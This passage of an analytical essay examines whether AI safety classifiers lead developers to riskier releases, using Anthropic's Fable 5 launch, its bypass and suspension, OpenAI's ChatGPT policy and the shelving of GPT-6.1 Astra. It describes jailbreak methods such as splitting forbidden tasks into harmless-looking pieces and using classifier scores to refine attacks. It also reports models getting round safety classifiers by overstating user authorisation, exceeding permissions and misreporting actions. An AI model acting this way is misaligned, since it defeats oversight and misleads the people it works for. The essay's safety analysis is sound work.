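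Refusal training would have helped much less against another method. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, split forbidden tasks into pieces that looked defensive or educational, each of which Anthropic's rules allow a model to answer. In four sessions the testers ended up with a working exploit, and a less capable model supplied the critical steps. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or their overall aim. No reasonable amount of refusal training would have made it decline these requests, because Anthropic wants it to answer them.

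The underlying model's behaviour can also affect whether the guardrail works. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few similar problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored exchanges, and the model was trying to finish the user's task each time. But a classifier is less of a substitute for safety training if a poorly trained model is more likely to try to get around it.

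## Do guardrails lead to riskier releases?

A good classifier lets a developer offer its model to more people, which is often why the developer built it. The wider release is reckless if it leads to more total expected harm than what the developer would have done without the classifier, not simply because a guardrail made it possible. This test is hard to apply because it is hard to find out what the developer would have done.

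### What the developer would otherwise have done

Whether a classifier reduces harm depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a model that could help attackers. If only vetted partners use it, the expected harm is 2 units a year, mainly because someone might steal the weights. Opening it to the public would add 100 units without a classifier, or 5 with one. The expected harm of a public release with a classifier is therefore 7 units a year, compared with 102 for a public release without one and 2 if only partners have access.

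| What the company does | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Vetted partners only | 2 |
| Public release without a classifier | 102 |
| Public release with a classifier | 7 |

The classifier works equally well whether the company would otherwise have released the model publicly or only to vetted partners. In the first case, it cuts expected harm from 102 to 7. In the second, it leads to a public release that raises expected harm from 2 to 7.

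Outsiders can seldom be sure what a company would have done, but they can estimate a probability. Let p be the chance that it would have released the model to the public without a classifier, and assume that otherwise it would have kept the model restricted. Let D be the harm that an unguarded public release would add, and g the share of that harm that the classifier fails to prevent. The expected addition is p·D without the classifier and g·D with it. The classifier therefore reduces expected harm only if

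p > g

In the example g is 5%, so the classifier does more good than harm if the chance of an unguarded release was above 5%.

A company that would never release a dangerous model unguarded has a p of 0, so any public release behind an imperfect classifier counts as raising harm, while a careless company with the same classifier passes easily. For the careful company, it's more useful to ask how much the release raises harm and how much people benefit from it.

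If the company would have kept serving only vetted partners, who use the model without the classifier, the expected risk reduction is zero. The offset ratio is a share of that reduction, so it is undefined here.

The realistic alternative is often a later release. If the company would have launched the same guarded model six months later, launching now adds half a year of the extra harm, or 2.5 units in the example. D is much smaller if another company is about to offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because attackers will soon have what they need anyway.

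The total should also include harm that a release prevents, for instance by helping programmers repair weaknesses before attackers find them, but not ordinary benefits such as faster software development. Because those benefits are left out, a release can fail the test and still be worth making.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic published much of its reasoning about Fable 5, so it is easier than usual to say what it would have done without its classifiers. In April 2026 it gave a similar model, Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. It said then that it hoped to offer such a model to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* remarks on how quickly the company moved from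 considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

At the launch on June 9, the organisations that already had Mythos Preview received Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted. Fable 5, the same model with the new classifiers added, was released to everyone. The classifiers against copying the model and building rival ones are aimed less at criminals than at other developers, who might not have comparable safeguards.

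In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. Outside developers using Fable through the API got a refusal unless they had chosen the fallback. Early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable performed about as well as the restricted model, Mythos 5, so most people in effect gained that model for most of what they did.

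Anthropic concluded that, without the classifiers, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers and could probably speed up an expert team developing a new biological weapon. In the company's trials, specialists found the model very good at searching the literature and combining knowledge from different fields, but poor at open-ended invention. Anthropic therefore judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, which a model crosses when it can replace the few world-leading experts such a project would need. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

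Falling back to Opus 4.8 limits what an attacker can gain. That model was already public, so an attacker whose request the classifiers catch gets nothing new. Fable adds to the danger only through requests the classifiers miss, and only to the extent that it answers them better than Opus 4.8 would.

Anthropic judged that its new safeguards significantly reduced the risk of novel weapons compared with releasing Fable 5 without them. That is probably right, but Anthropic had said in April that it would not make such a release. The more likely alternatives were to keep the model restricted or launch it later. The public release almost certainly added some risk of misuse compared with keeping the model restricted, because the classifiers are imperfect and far more people could now try to get past them.

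How much it added is harder to say. The system card describes the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model", with significant uncertainty. But that estimate covers both developing and deploying the model. Anthropic thought a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological capabilities without the guardrails, for example by stealing the weights. That danger would have existed even if only vetted partners had ever used the model.

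Wider access also created risks that these classifiers were not designed to prevent. Anthropic considers what a model might do by itself as well as what criminals might do with it. Mythos Preview had only a few users, but with Fable on general release, Anthropic had to consider whether the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. It had already accepted those possibilities with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and it rated the overall risk from Fable's own misbehaviour as very low. Still, a filter for dangerous requests offers little protection when the model misbehaves while carrying out a harmless one.

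Fable probably didn't prevent much harm in return, at least in the areas where it was most dangerous. Its classifiers sent most security and biology work to Opus, so the people with Mythos 5 were best placed to use the model for defence. Fable's benefits were mostly ordinary. For example, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable converted a very large body of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months.

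### The bypass, the suspension and the return

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards within days of the launch. According to Anthropic, the method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

When the US government learned of this, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The June 12 order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government intervention had previously led to the suspension of general access to a model.

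Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what the bypass had allowed. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass added almost nothing to expected harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extremely strong.

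Anthropic says the method reached only into the safety margin. This is a reasonable defence of the design, because a wide margin is supposed to absorb small failures. But the company spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. On June 12, officials had a report of a bypass in a very capable model and little way to tell how far it went.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests from the administration to take Fable off the market voluntarily. He had good reason to resist if, as Anthropic's evidence indicated, the leaked abilities were widely available. But a chief executive who trusted the classifiers too much would probably have resisted as well, so we can't tell from his refusal whether he did.

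The government let the less protected model return first. On June 26 it approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The public had to wait until July 1 for Fable. Officials may have trusted limits on who could use the model more than limits on what it would answer. Starting with American organisations may also have made it easier to meet an order about foreign nationals.

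Fable returned with the new classifier, which produced more false alarms. Within days, users complained that the model blocked basic biology questions and restricted their coding more than before. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests would now go to Opus 4.8 and promised to get better at distinguishing them from misuse. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions predates this classifier, so it may understate how often users encountered the safeguards in July.

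The suspension gave Anthropic the kind of feedback that AI developers usually lack. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed no dangerous ability, but the public still lost access to the company's best model for nearly three weeks because of it. A developer that expects such a penalty has a strong reason to keep a wide safety margin, but less reason to worry about dangers that nobody reports to the government.

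Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The first score is close to the comparison the counterfactual test requires. If other models will already do the same thing, a jailbreak adds little harm even if it works every time.

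Outsiders also gained more say over later releases. Anthropic offered government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and OpenAI gave the government a required preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July. This limits a developer's freedom in responding to a new guardrail, but only if the testers are able and willing to delay a release. Hedlund listed that freedom as one of the conditions for compensation.

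### Compensation and caution at Anthropic

The release closely fits the definition of risk compensation. Anthropic had a model it considered too dangerous for the public, built a filter, and then released the model to the public behind it. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described the strict settings as a way to release the model "both safely and quickly", and in the system card it said that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

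Anthropic had a financial incentive to release Fable quickly. Fable cost twice as much to use as the company's Opus models, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in competition with OpenAI. It launched Fable even though the UK's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. That progress weakens the reassurance from more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing that found no universal jailbreak.

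By August, Anthropic was publicly citing its safeguards as part of its case for not slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI paused some of its own work, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Those measures included more than classifiers, and Anthropic later did delay training its next model. But a company that treats its safeguards as a reason not to slow down is reasoning much like Peltzman's drivers.

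The argument that Anthropic acted cautiously rests on the sacrifices it made. It set a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would annoy customers, and doubled the staff working on its safeguards. It also began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. None of this would make sense if the company had regarded the classifiers as a formality before launch.

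Anthropic saved time by launching with classifiers that diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, rather than waiting until they could separate dangerous biology questions from ordinary ones. This shortcut mainly affected students and scientists with harmless questions, and did not itself let through any additional dangerous requests. Cutting testing short would have been riskier, because undiscovered weaknesses help attackers. AISI's brief testing period is therefore a better reason for concern than anything the company said about speed.

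Both readings can be true, since the classifiers caused a wider release and Anthropic took unusual care over them. By the strict test, the release probably raised expected harm, because Anthropic was unlikely to have released the model without guardrails. The increase may well have been small, and people got a lot of useful work out of the model. But the size of the increase depends on how often skilled attackers get through, which Anthropic was least able to measure before launch.

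The company's later changes may be better evidence of compensation than the launch. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the settings were deliberately conservative at first and that fallbacks for harmless requests should decline. If they decline because the classifiers have become more accurate, users benefit with no loss of safety. If they decline because the company has loosened the settings without improving accuracy, a larger number of dangerous requests will get through. Users would notice the same improvement in either case, so the company can't use complaints or satisfaction to tell which change it has made.

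### OpenAI's plan to relax ChatGPT

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave new safety tools as a reason for loosening other protections. In his announcement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, but that it had now mitigated the serious problems and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

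The restrictions were fairly new. In spring 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged destructive feelings and even psychotic episodes, and OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. There were also several cases of young or vulnerable people confiding in chatbots. The company made ChatGPT more reserved, and when GPT-5 came out, many users complained that it was cold. Altman now promised to let users choose a warmer, more human tone and, from December, to let adults who had verified their age have erotic conversations.

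The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT respond more like a real person* describes what was probably the most important of the tools. Since September OpenAI had been testing a system that passed messages to a stricter model when a user mentioned mental distress, illness or emotional conflict. This is an external guardrail, but unlike Fable's fallback, it uses a model chosen for its caution rather than its lack of ability. OpenAI had also introduced parental controls in September, and the erotic conversations would require an age check.

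Altman's stated reasoning was an example of risk compensation. Whether it would have raised total harm again depends on what OpenAI would have done without the new tools. OpenAI had already begun adjusting GPT-5's personality in response to complaints, so it might well have made ChatGPT warmer anyway. In the earlier formula, p was much higher for ChatGPT's tone than for Fable's hacking skills. If OpenAI was going to loosen the tone regardless, a system that passed people in distress to a more careful model probably reduced harm.

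The tools may not have covered the risks that the relaxation would create. Some people who come to depend on a friendly chatbot will never tell it that they are unhappy. Their conversations look pleasant, so a system that reacts to signs of distress would not respond. For that kind of harm, g could be close to 1 even if the system handles obvious crises well. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so a protection that failed one user in 100,000 would fail more than 9,000 people a week.

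OpenAI kept adding protections after the announcement. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) says that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI would notify if they seemed to need support. It also describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Emotional dependence is most likely to develop in long conversations, so OpenAI would have done better to have such tests before declaring the serious problems mitigated. But companies also improve safeguards that already work, and the new tests don't prove that the October claim was wrong.

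OpenAI delayed the launch of erotic conversations from December to the first quarter of 2026, then in March put the plan on hold indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that staff worried about unhealthy attachments and about minors seeing sexual content, while investors thought the risks too great for a feature that would add little to the business. The company said it wanted to study the effects of such conversations before deciding. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, adds that OpenAI was turning towards products for businesses and already faced lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and the existing limits still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

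Earlier safety training was one of the obstacles. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual conversations, and Android Authority reports that this made it difficult to train them to have such conversations. Safety training may therefore protect against hasty relaxation of restrictions in a way that a classifier can't, because it is harder to remove.

The plan's failure is only modest evidence that developers resist risk compensation. OpenAI stopped when a risky feature was expected to bring in little money and the company was already in court over similar harm. The lawsuits may have helped, since they made the company bear some of the loss that users would otherwise bear. Fable 5 offered its developer far more revenue, and most of the people an attacker might hurt with it would not be customers.

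### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of the model's own behaviour. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in telling them what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions.

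OpenAI had been trying to make the model give up less easily. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new version was less prone to "laziness" on difficult tasks but sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. A model that keeps looking for ways to finish a task will more often find one its user would have forbidden. Jain described this as a trade-off, and OpenAI decided that the model's greater persistence did not justify the added risk.

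OpenAI had treated its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, differently. It was the first model the company had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and strengthened its safeguards. It then released the model, but kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI says it protects against misuse in several layers, with refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and monitoring for abuse afterwards.

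External guardrails suit the danger in GPT-6 Astra better than the one in GPT-6.1. A classifier can often recognise a request for help with hacking. But when a customer asks an agent to tidy up a database and it deletes something it shouldn't, the request is harmless, and the agent's report may be polite but false. To catch this, a monitor has to compare the report with a record of everything the agent did and with what the customer allowed. OpenAI says it does this general kind of monitoring internally, using the complete record of what Astra and similar models do, including their written reasoning. It still chose not to offer GPT-6.1 to customers with a monitor attached.

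This is good evidence that OpenAI does not treat external safeguards as making up for every fault in a model. It is weaker evidence that the company would hold back a model to protect people who aren't its customers. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work harms the paying customer, and businesses won't rely on such a product for long. Here, OpenAI's commercial interest was aligned with public safety. The two would conflict if a model behaved well for customers but could help someone attack a hospital.

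The timing also matters, because OpenAI had disclosed several incidents since July in which its agents broke out of their limits, and had just paused training of its most capable models after another one. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that the company has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it gives to users. She was probably sincere, but releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been hard to defend that week, whatever the company's usual standard.

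OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The new model was again rated critical for cybersecurity and high for biology and chemistry. It was also OpenAI's first public model rated high for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the company responded to these ratings by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests.

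So OpenAI kept releasing more dangerous capabilities behind stronger guardrails, even after refusing to release a model that misbehaved on its own. We can't tell from this whether it also corrected the fault in GPT-6.1. Running GPT-6.1 and its successor on the same tasks, with the monitoring switched off, would show whether OpenAI had trained the successor to stay within its instructions or had mainly put more checks around it.

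## Overconfident claims about guardrails

A developer that releases a powerful model behind a classifier has to tell customers, governments and its own managers how well the classifier works. Its claims are overconfident if they are stronger than its tests support. Other claims are true but easy to misread. If a company reports that its testers tried for a week to get past the classifier and failed, some readers will conclude that nobody can get past it.

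Either kind of claim can lead people to trust a classifier too much. In the earlier calculation with two safeguards, such misplaced trust turned a benefit into a loss, and the same calculation gives a simple rule for when this happens. Let b be the share of dangerous requests that the developer believes its classifier misses, and g the share it really misses. The developer relaxes its training until the model fails 1/√b times as often as before, and the classifier lets a share g of those failures through. The system is therefore worse than before if

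g > √b

In the earlier example, the developer believed the classifier's miss rate was 1%, so the break-even point was a true miss rate of 10%. If the developer believes the miss rate is only 0.01%, the classifier makes things worse once the true rate exceeds 1%. So even a very good classifier can do harm if its developer thinks it is nearly perfect.

### What a thousand hours of failed attacks can show

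When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that an outside bug bounty, which paid people for successful attacks, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour of effort. The chance that they find none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−rT)

The chance that a bounty finds no universal jailbreaks is 5% when rT is about 3. With T = 1,000 hours, r is then 0.003, or 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, because at any higher rate a bounty of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding none. A rate of 1 per 1,000 hours is easily consistent with the result, because 37% of such bounties would find none at that rate.

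The bound also limits what a developer can claim about the cost of an attack. At a rate of 3 per 1,000 hours, finding a universal jailbreak takes about 333 hours on average. If an attacker's time costs $100 an hour (an invented figure), that is about $33,000, which a criminal gang could afford. To show with the same confidence that a jailbreak costs at least a given amount on average, a developer needs failed attacks that cost about three times that amount in total.

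| Hours of failed attacks | Highest rate they leave open (95% bound) | Lowest average cost they support, at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 per 1,000 hours | $670 |
| 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 hours | $33,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 per 1,000 hours | $1 million |

The bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3, because that chance also depends on what we already knew. Earlier models give little reason to expect a perfect defence. Computer Weekly reports that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Given this record, Fable 5 probably has a universal jailbreak too, and the bounty is better treated as evidence about how long it takes to find.

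### What the bounty hunters attacked

According to Anthropic's system card, the public bounty received about 100,000 attempts, which the company believed took on the order of 1,000 hours, or an average of 36 seconds each. If the true total were 500 hours, the upper bound would double to 6 per 1,000 hours.

A bigger problem is that participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Opus was behind the same classifier and a similar probe, which Anthropic had trained on the same data but fitted to Opus. A smaller private competition did use Fable, and none of its 2,000 submissions produced a successful jailbreak of any kind. The upper bound on the success rate from that competition is 1.5 per 1,000 submissions, fifty times the public bounty's 0.03, so by this measure the evidence is much weaker for the product Anthropic released.

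The public bounty did produce two jailbreaks that each worked on one task. Anthropic describes both tasks as among the simpler ones in its set, with more legitimate uses. It is correct to leave them out of a count of universal jailbreaks, but a reader who doesn't know the term may think every attack failed.

Future attackers may also work differently from the bounty hunters. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after the classifier blocked it. A customer with API access can do both. Anthropic lists these restrictions among its reasons for caution.

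The upper bound also depends on the attackers' skill. AISI's testers had a partial jailbreak within days. If people that skilled had contributed only 50 of the bounty's 1,000 hours, the upper bound for attackers like them would be 60 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or one every 17 hours. AISI warned against using its timings to compare Fable's robustness with that of other models, because its team had spent much of the time adapting its methods to long tasks. The team was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model, and thought that further changes might make the jailbreak work for a complete task.

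The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because some attacks take days to build. Trajectory Labs found a way to make Opus 4.8, running behind Fable's safeguards, exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The team had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the final one. If a thousand people each try for an hour, none of them gets as far as someone who works for a week, even though together they spend 1,000 hours.

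Another of Anthropic's partners tried 30 published jailbreaks on Fable, and the model complied with none of the harmful requests. But AISI got past the safeguards on single requests with a jailbreak its own testers had developed. Published jailbreaks mainly test whether a developer has fixed publicly known weaknesses.

Inside information also makes testing more productive. Anthropic had earlier given British and American government testers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks. An attacker who sees a score fall from 0.9 to 0.7 knows that a change to the attack is working, which a block alone would not show.

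Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, came out without pre-release testing by AISI. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. Someone comparing the two launches could easily take the lack of an AISI warning about Fable 5.1 as a good sign.

### Whether Anthropic claimed too much

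Anthropic's statement about the bounty was broadly accurate. In the launch announcement, the company mentioned AISI's progress right after this statement and admitted that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. In the system card, it said it expected its classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That is a modest standard for a defence against a state or a well-funded gang, and Anthropic relied on other measures to detect attackers who got through.

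Anthropic's claims about how much Fable could help an attacker were less careful. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that Fable gave no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers had reacted consistently throughout its tests of hacking ability. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. Three weeks after the launch, Anthropic wrote without qualification in its post on redeploying the model that Fable provided no unique offensive capabilities.

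The tests support the narrower claim that Fable gives little extra help to people who don't try to get past its classifiers, though there are exceptions. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn known browser bugs into working attacks, the safeguards missed three of 410 attempts. They flagged the rest after an average of 27 turns, and in many of these the model had already done some work before the flag.

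News reports made the bounty result sound stronger. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* repeated the 1,000-hour figure and added that independent testers had also failed to find critical bypasses, which it presented as a sign of robustness. Neither that article nor Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* mentioned AISI's progress or explained that the public bounty had used Opus. Anthropic had disclosed the use of Opus only in a system card of more than 300 pages.

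Critics exaggerated in the other direction. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said the guardrails were meant to ensure that nobody could use Fable to create cyberattacks, and reported that people had bypassed them within days. Anthropic had never promised that much. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had read the report by Amazon's researchers that led to Fable's suspension. She told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic had shown her the report, but she was one of the few outsiders to comment on the evidence itself.

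In another dispute, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable soon after the launch and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable and that the rest contained only general, public information. Pliny had gotten past the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but the separate classifiers against the worst dangers still worked.

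This reply may well be right, but it implies that the failure of the model's own refusals is unimportant because the classifiers are still there. Developers who believe that have less reason to improve the refusals. Anthropic also searched recent usage and found no sign that anyone had used Fable to produce truly dangerous material. This is somewhat reassuring, but a request disguised well enough to fool a classifier might fool the reviewers too.

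Arguments like these are hard to settle because the two sides often mean different things by a jailbreak. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. They should block ransomware, for instance, and searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. They aren't meant to block every search for vulnerabilities, since programmers need to find flaws to fix them. With this list, an outsider can tell whether a reported bypass reached something the classifiers were supposed to stop. The list would have been more useful at launch, because a company that defines a jailbreak after a dispute can choose the definition that makes it look best.

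Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. The score depends partly on the tools attackers already have. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

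The score is a sensible measure of harm, but it doesn't reliably measure the quality of the guardrail. If rival models improve, the same classifier failure gets a lower score, so a developer could report fewer serious jailbreaks without having improved its safeguards.

### OpenAI's open classifiers

In late October 2025 OpenAI released two classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, that anyone can download and run. Previously, a business that wanted its own classifier had to collect examples of forbidden content and train a model on them, and do so again whenever its rules changed. OpenAI's classifiers apply a written policy, so the business only has to edit the policy.

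Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, reported that releasing the tools might give businesses a false sense of security, because attackers can download the classifiers too. They can study the weights and, without the business noticing, have software try hundreds of thousands of prompts until one gets through. Prompts they develop this way sometimes work on closed models as well. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Mila research institute, said the release would make it easier to bypass these classifiers and similar safeguards.

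Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that sharing defences might do some harm in the short term, but argued that it makes them stronger over time, because more researchers can find and fix the weaknesses. He also thought the classifiers would help small companies that could never train their own. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that determined attackers succeed anyway. His group had found, by accident, a method that got past the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. In his view, open classifiers are useful against people who don't try very hard.

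Trager's defence is persuasive for a business that knows this limit, but less reassuring for one that tests the classifier with ordinary misuse and then relies on the average miss rate. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests from casual users and 95% of those from determined attackers. If determined attackers send just under a tenth of the dangerous requests, the overall miss rate is 10%, the break-even point in the two-safeguard example.

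Krueger warns that attackers can easily beat the classifiers, but a false sense of security also depends on what businesses believe, and Nolan offers no evidence about that. Some businesses may trust the classifiers more because they come from OpenAI, while others may trust them less because anyone can inspect them. Many of the intended uses are also mundane, such as stopping a shop's chatbot from being rude or revealing its refund policy, so overconfidence there would do the shop little harm.

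Businesses might still overestimate the classifiers because changing the rules is easy. A manager can take a minute to add a sentence forbidding medical advice, but measuring how reliably the classifier enforces that rule takes hundreds of test conversations. Under the older method, a business at least had to collect examples of what it wanted to forbid and could use some of them for testing.

### What Vassilev's proof establishes

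Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a mathematical proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that makes the AI disregard them. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which showed that a mathematical theory built from a finite set of basic statements either contains a contradiction or leaves something it can't prove, and that adding more statements doesn't fix this. Vassilev argues that the same is true of adding guardrails, because people can express a harmful intention in ordinary language in endlessly many ways.

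If the proof is sound, a developer that calls its guardrails unbreakable is wrong, however many tests they have passed. But the proof includes no method for finding a prompt that breaks them, and no estimate of whether finding one would take an hour or a century. A developer needs that estimate before deciding how much to rely on a classifier. A classifier that fails on one request in a billion and one that fails on half of all requests are both imperfect in Vassilev's sense.

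The result must also depend on the AI being useful. A system that refused every request would have no such prompt, but nobody would want it. Developers can't use the proof to decide how much over-refusal to accept.

It also gives no reason to prefer safety training to external guardrails. Help Net Security cites a Stanford finding that fine-tuning attacks got past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas Vassilev's result is about prompts. The Stanford researchers concluded that safeguards inside a model aren't enough by themselves, which is an argument for adding external ones.

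Vassilev concludes that developers should keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails after each discovery and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can spend. Anthropic similarly says it aims to make jailbreaking Fable so slow and costly that it can detect jailbreaks before anyone uses them widely. The thousand-hour bounty is evidence for this kind of claim, but only up to the modest cost calculated above.

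### Companies and engineers that rely on the claim

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't repeat the developer's tests, so it has to rely on what the developer publishes or on news reports about it. The company may overestimate both how much the guardrails cover and how strong they are.

Suppose a bank builds a customer service assistant on Fable after reading that its cyber safeguards are the strongest Anthropic has ever applied. The cyber classifiers should block a request for a phishing email that delivers malware, but Anthropic lists fraud and scams without malware as outside their scope. Other classifiers may cover some of these, but the bank can't infer that from the bounty. If it dropped its own fraud filter because of the bounty result, it would be relying on a test that didn't cover fraud without malware.

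Even security professionals can misjudge what a guarded model offers. Chris Boehm, a technology officer at the security company Zero Networks, welcomed Fable's release because he thought everyone could now use it on their own code and defenders could work as fast as attackers. But Fable's classifiers routed much of that work to Opus 4.8. A company that delayed other security work because it expected Mythos-level help would have got less help than it had planned on.

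Engineers may also treat safety as a separate component that another team supplies. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Many didn't think the questions in guidelines for responsible AI were theirs to answer, or that they had the power to answer them. They often thought this work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain. Modern software development encourages this, because engineers assemble software from parts that other people made and rarely see the finished product in use.

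These interviews took place before Anthropic published its first constitutional classifiers, so the engineers weren't reacting to guardrails of that kind. The study is good evidence that responsibility can get lost between teams, but it doesn't show that a guardrail makes the problem worse. A classifier could make it worse by giving engineers a component to point to when asked who is handling safety. But engineers who think safety is someone else's job already take little care, so a guardrail can't reduce it much. It might change the behaviour of conscientious engineers more, especially if they have read that outsiders attacked it for 1,000 hours and failed.

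## What evidence would show offsetting

Showing that a classifier made a developer less careful requires knowing what the developer would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Even Anthropic's staff could only guess how Fable 5 would have behaved if the same people had trained it in the same months without classifiers.

Economists have the same problem when they study a new law. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Researchers can see how many people in those states had insurance afterwards, but not how many would have had it without the expansion. They have to estimate that number from data they can observe, such as changes in insurance coverage in states that did not expand Medicaid.

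A good estimate of how much safety training an AI developer would have done without a classifier could show that the classifier led it to do less, but not whether the reduction was harmful or an efficient substitution.

### Findings that leave the question open

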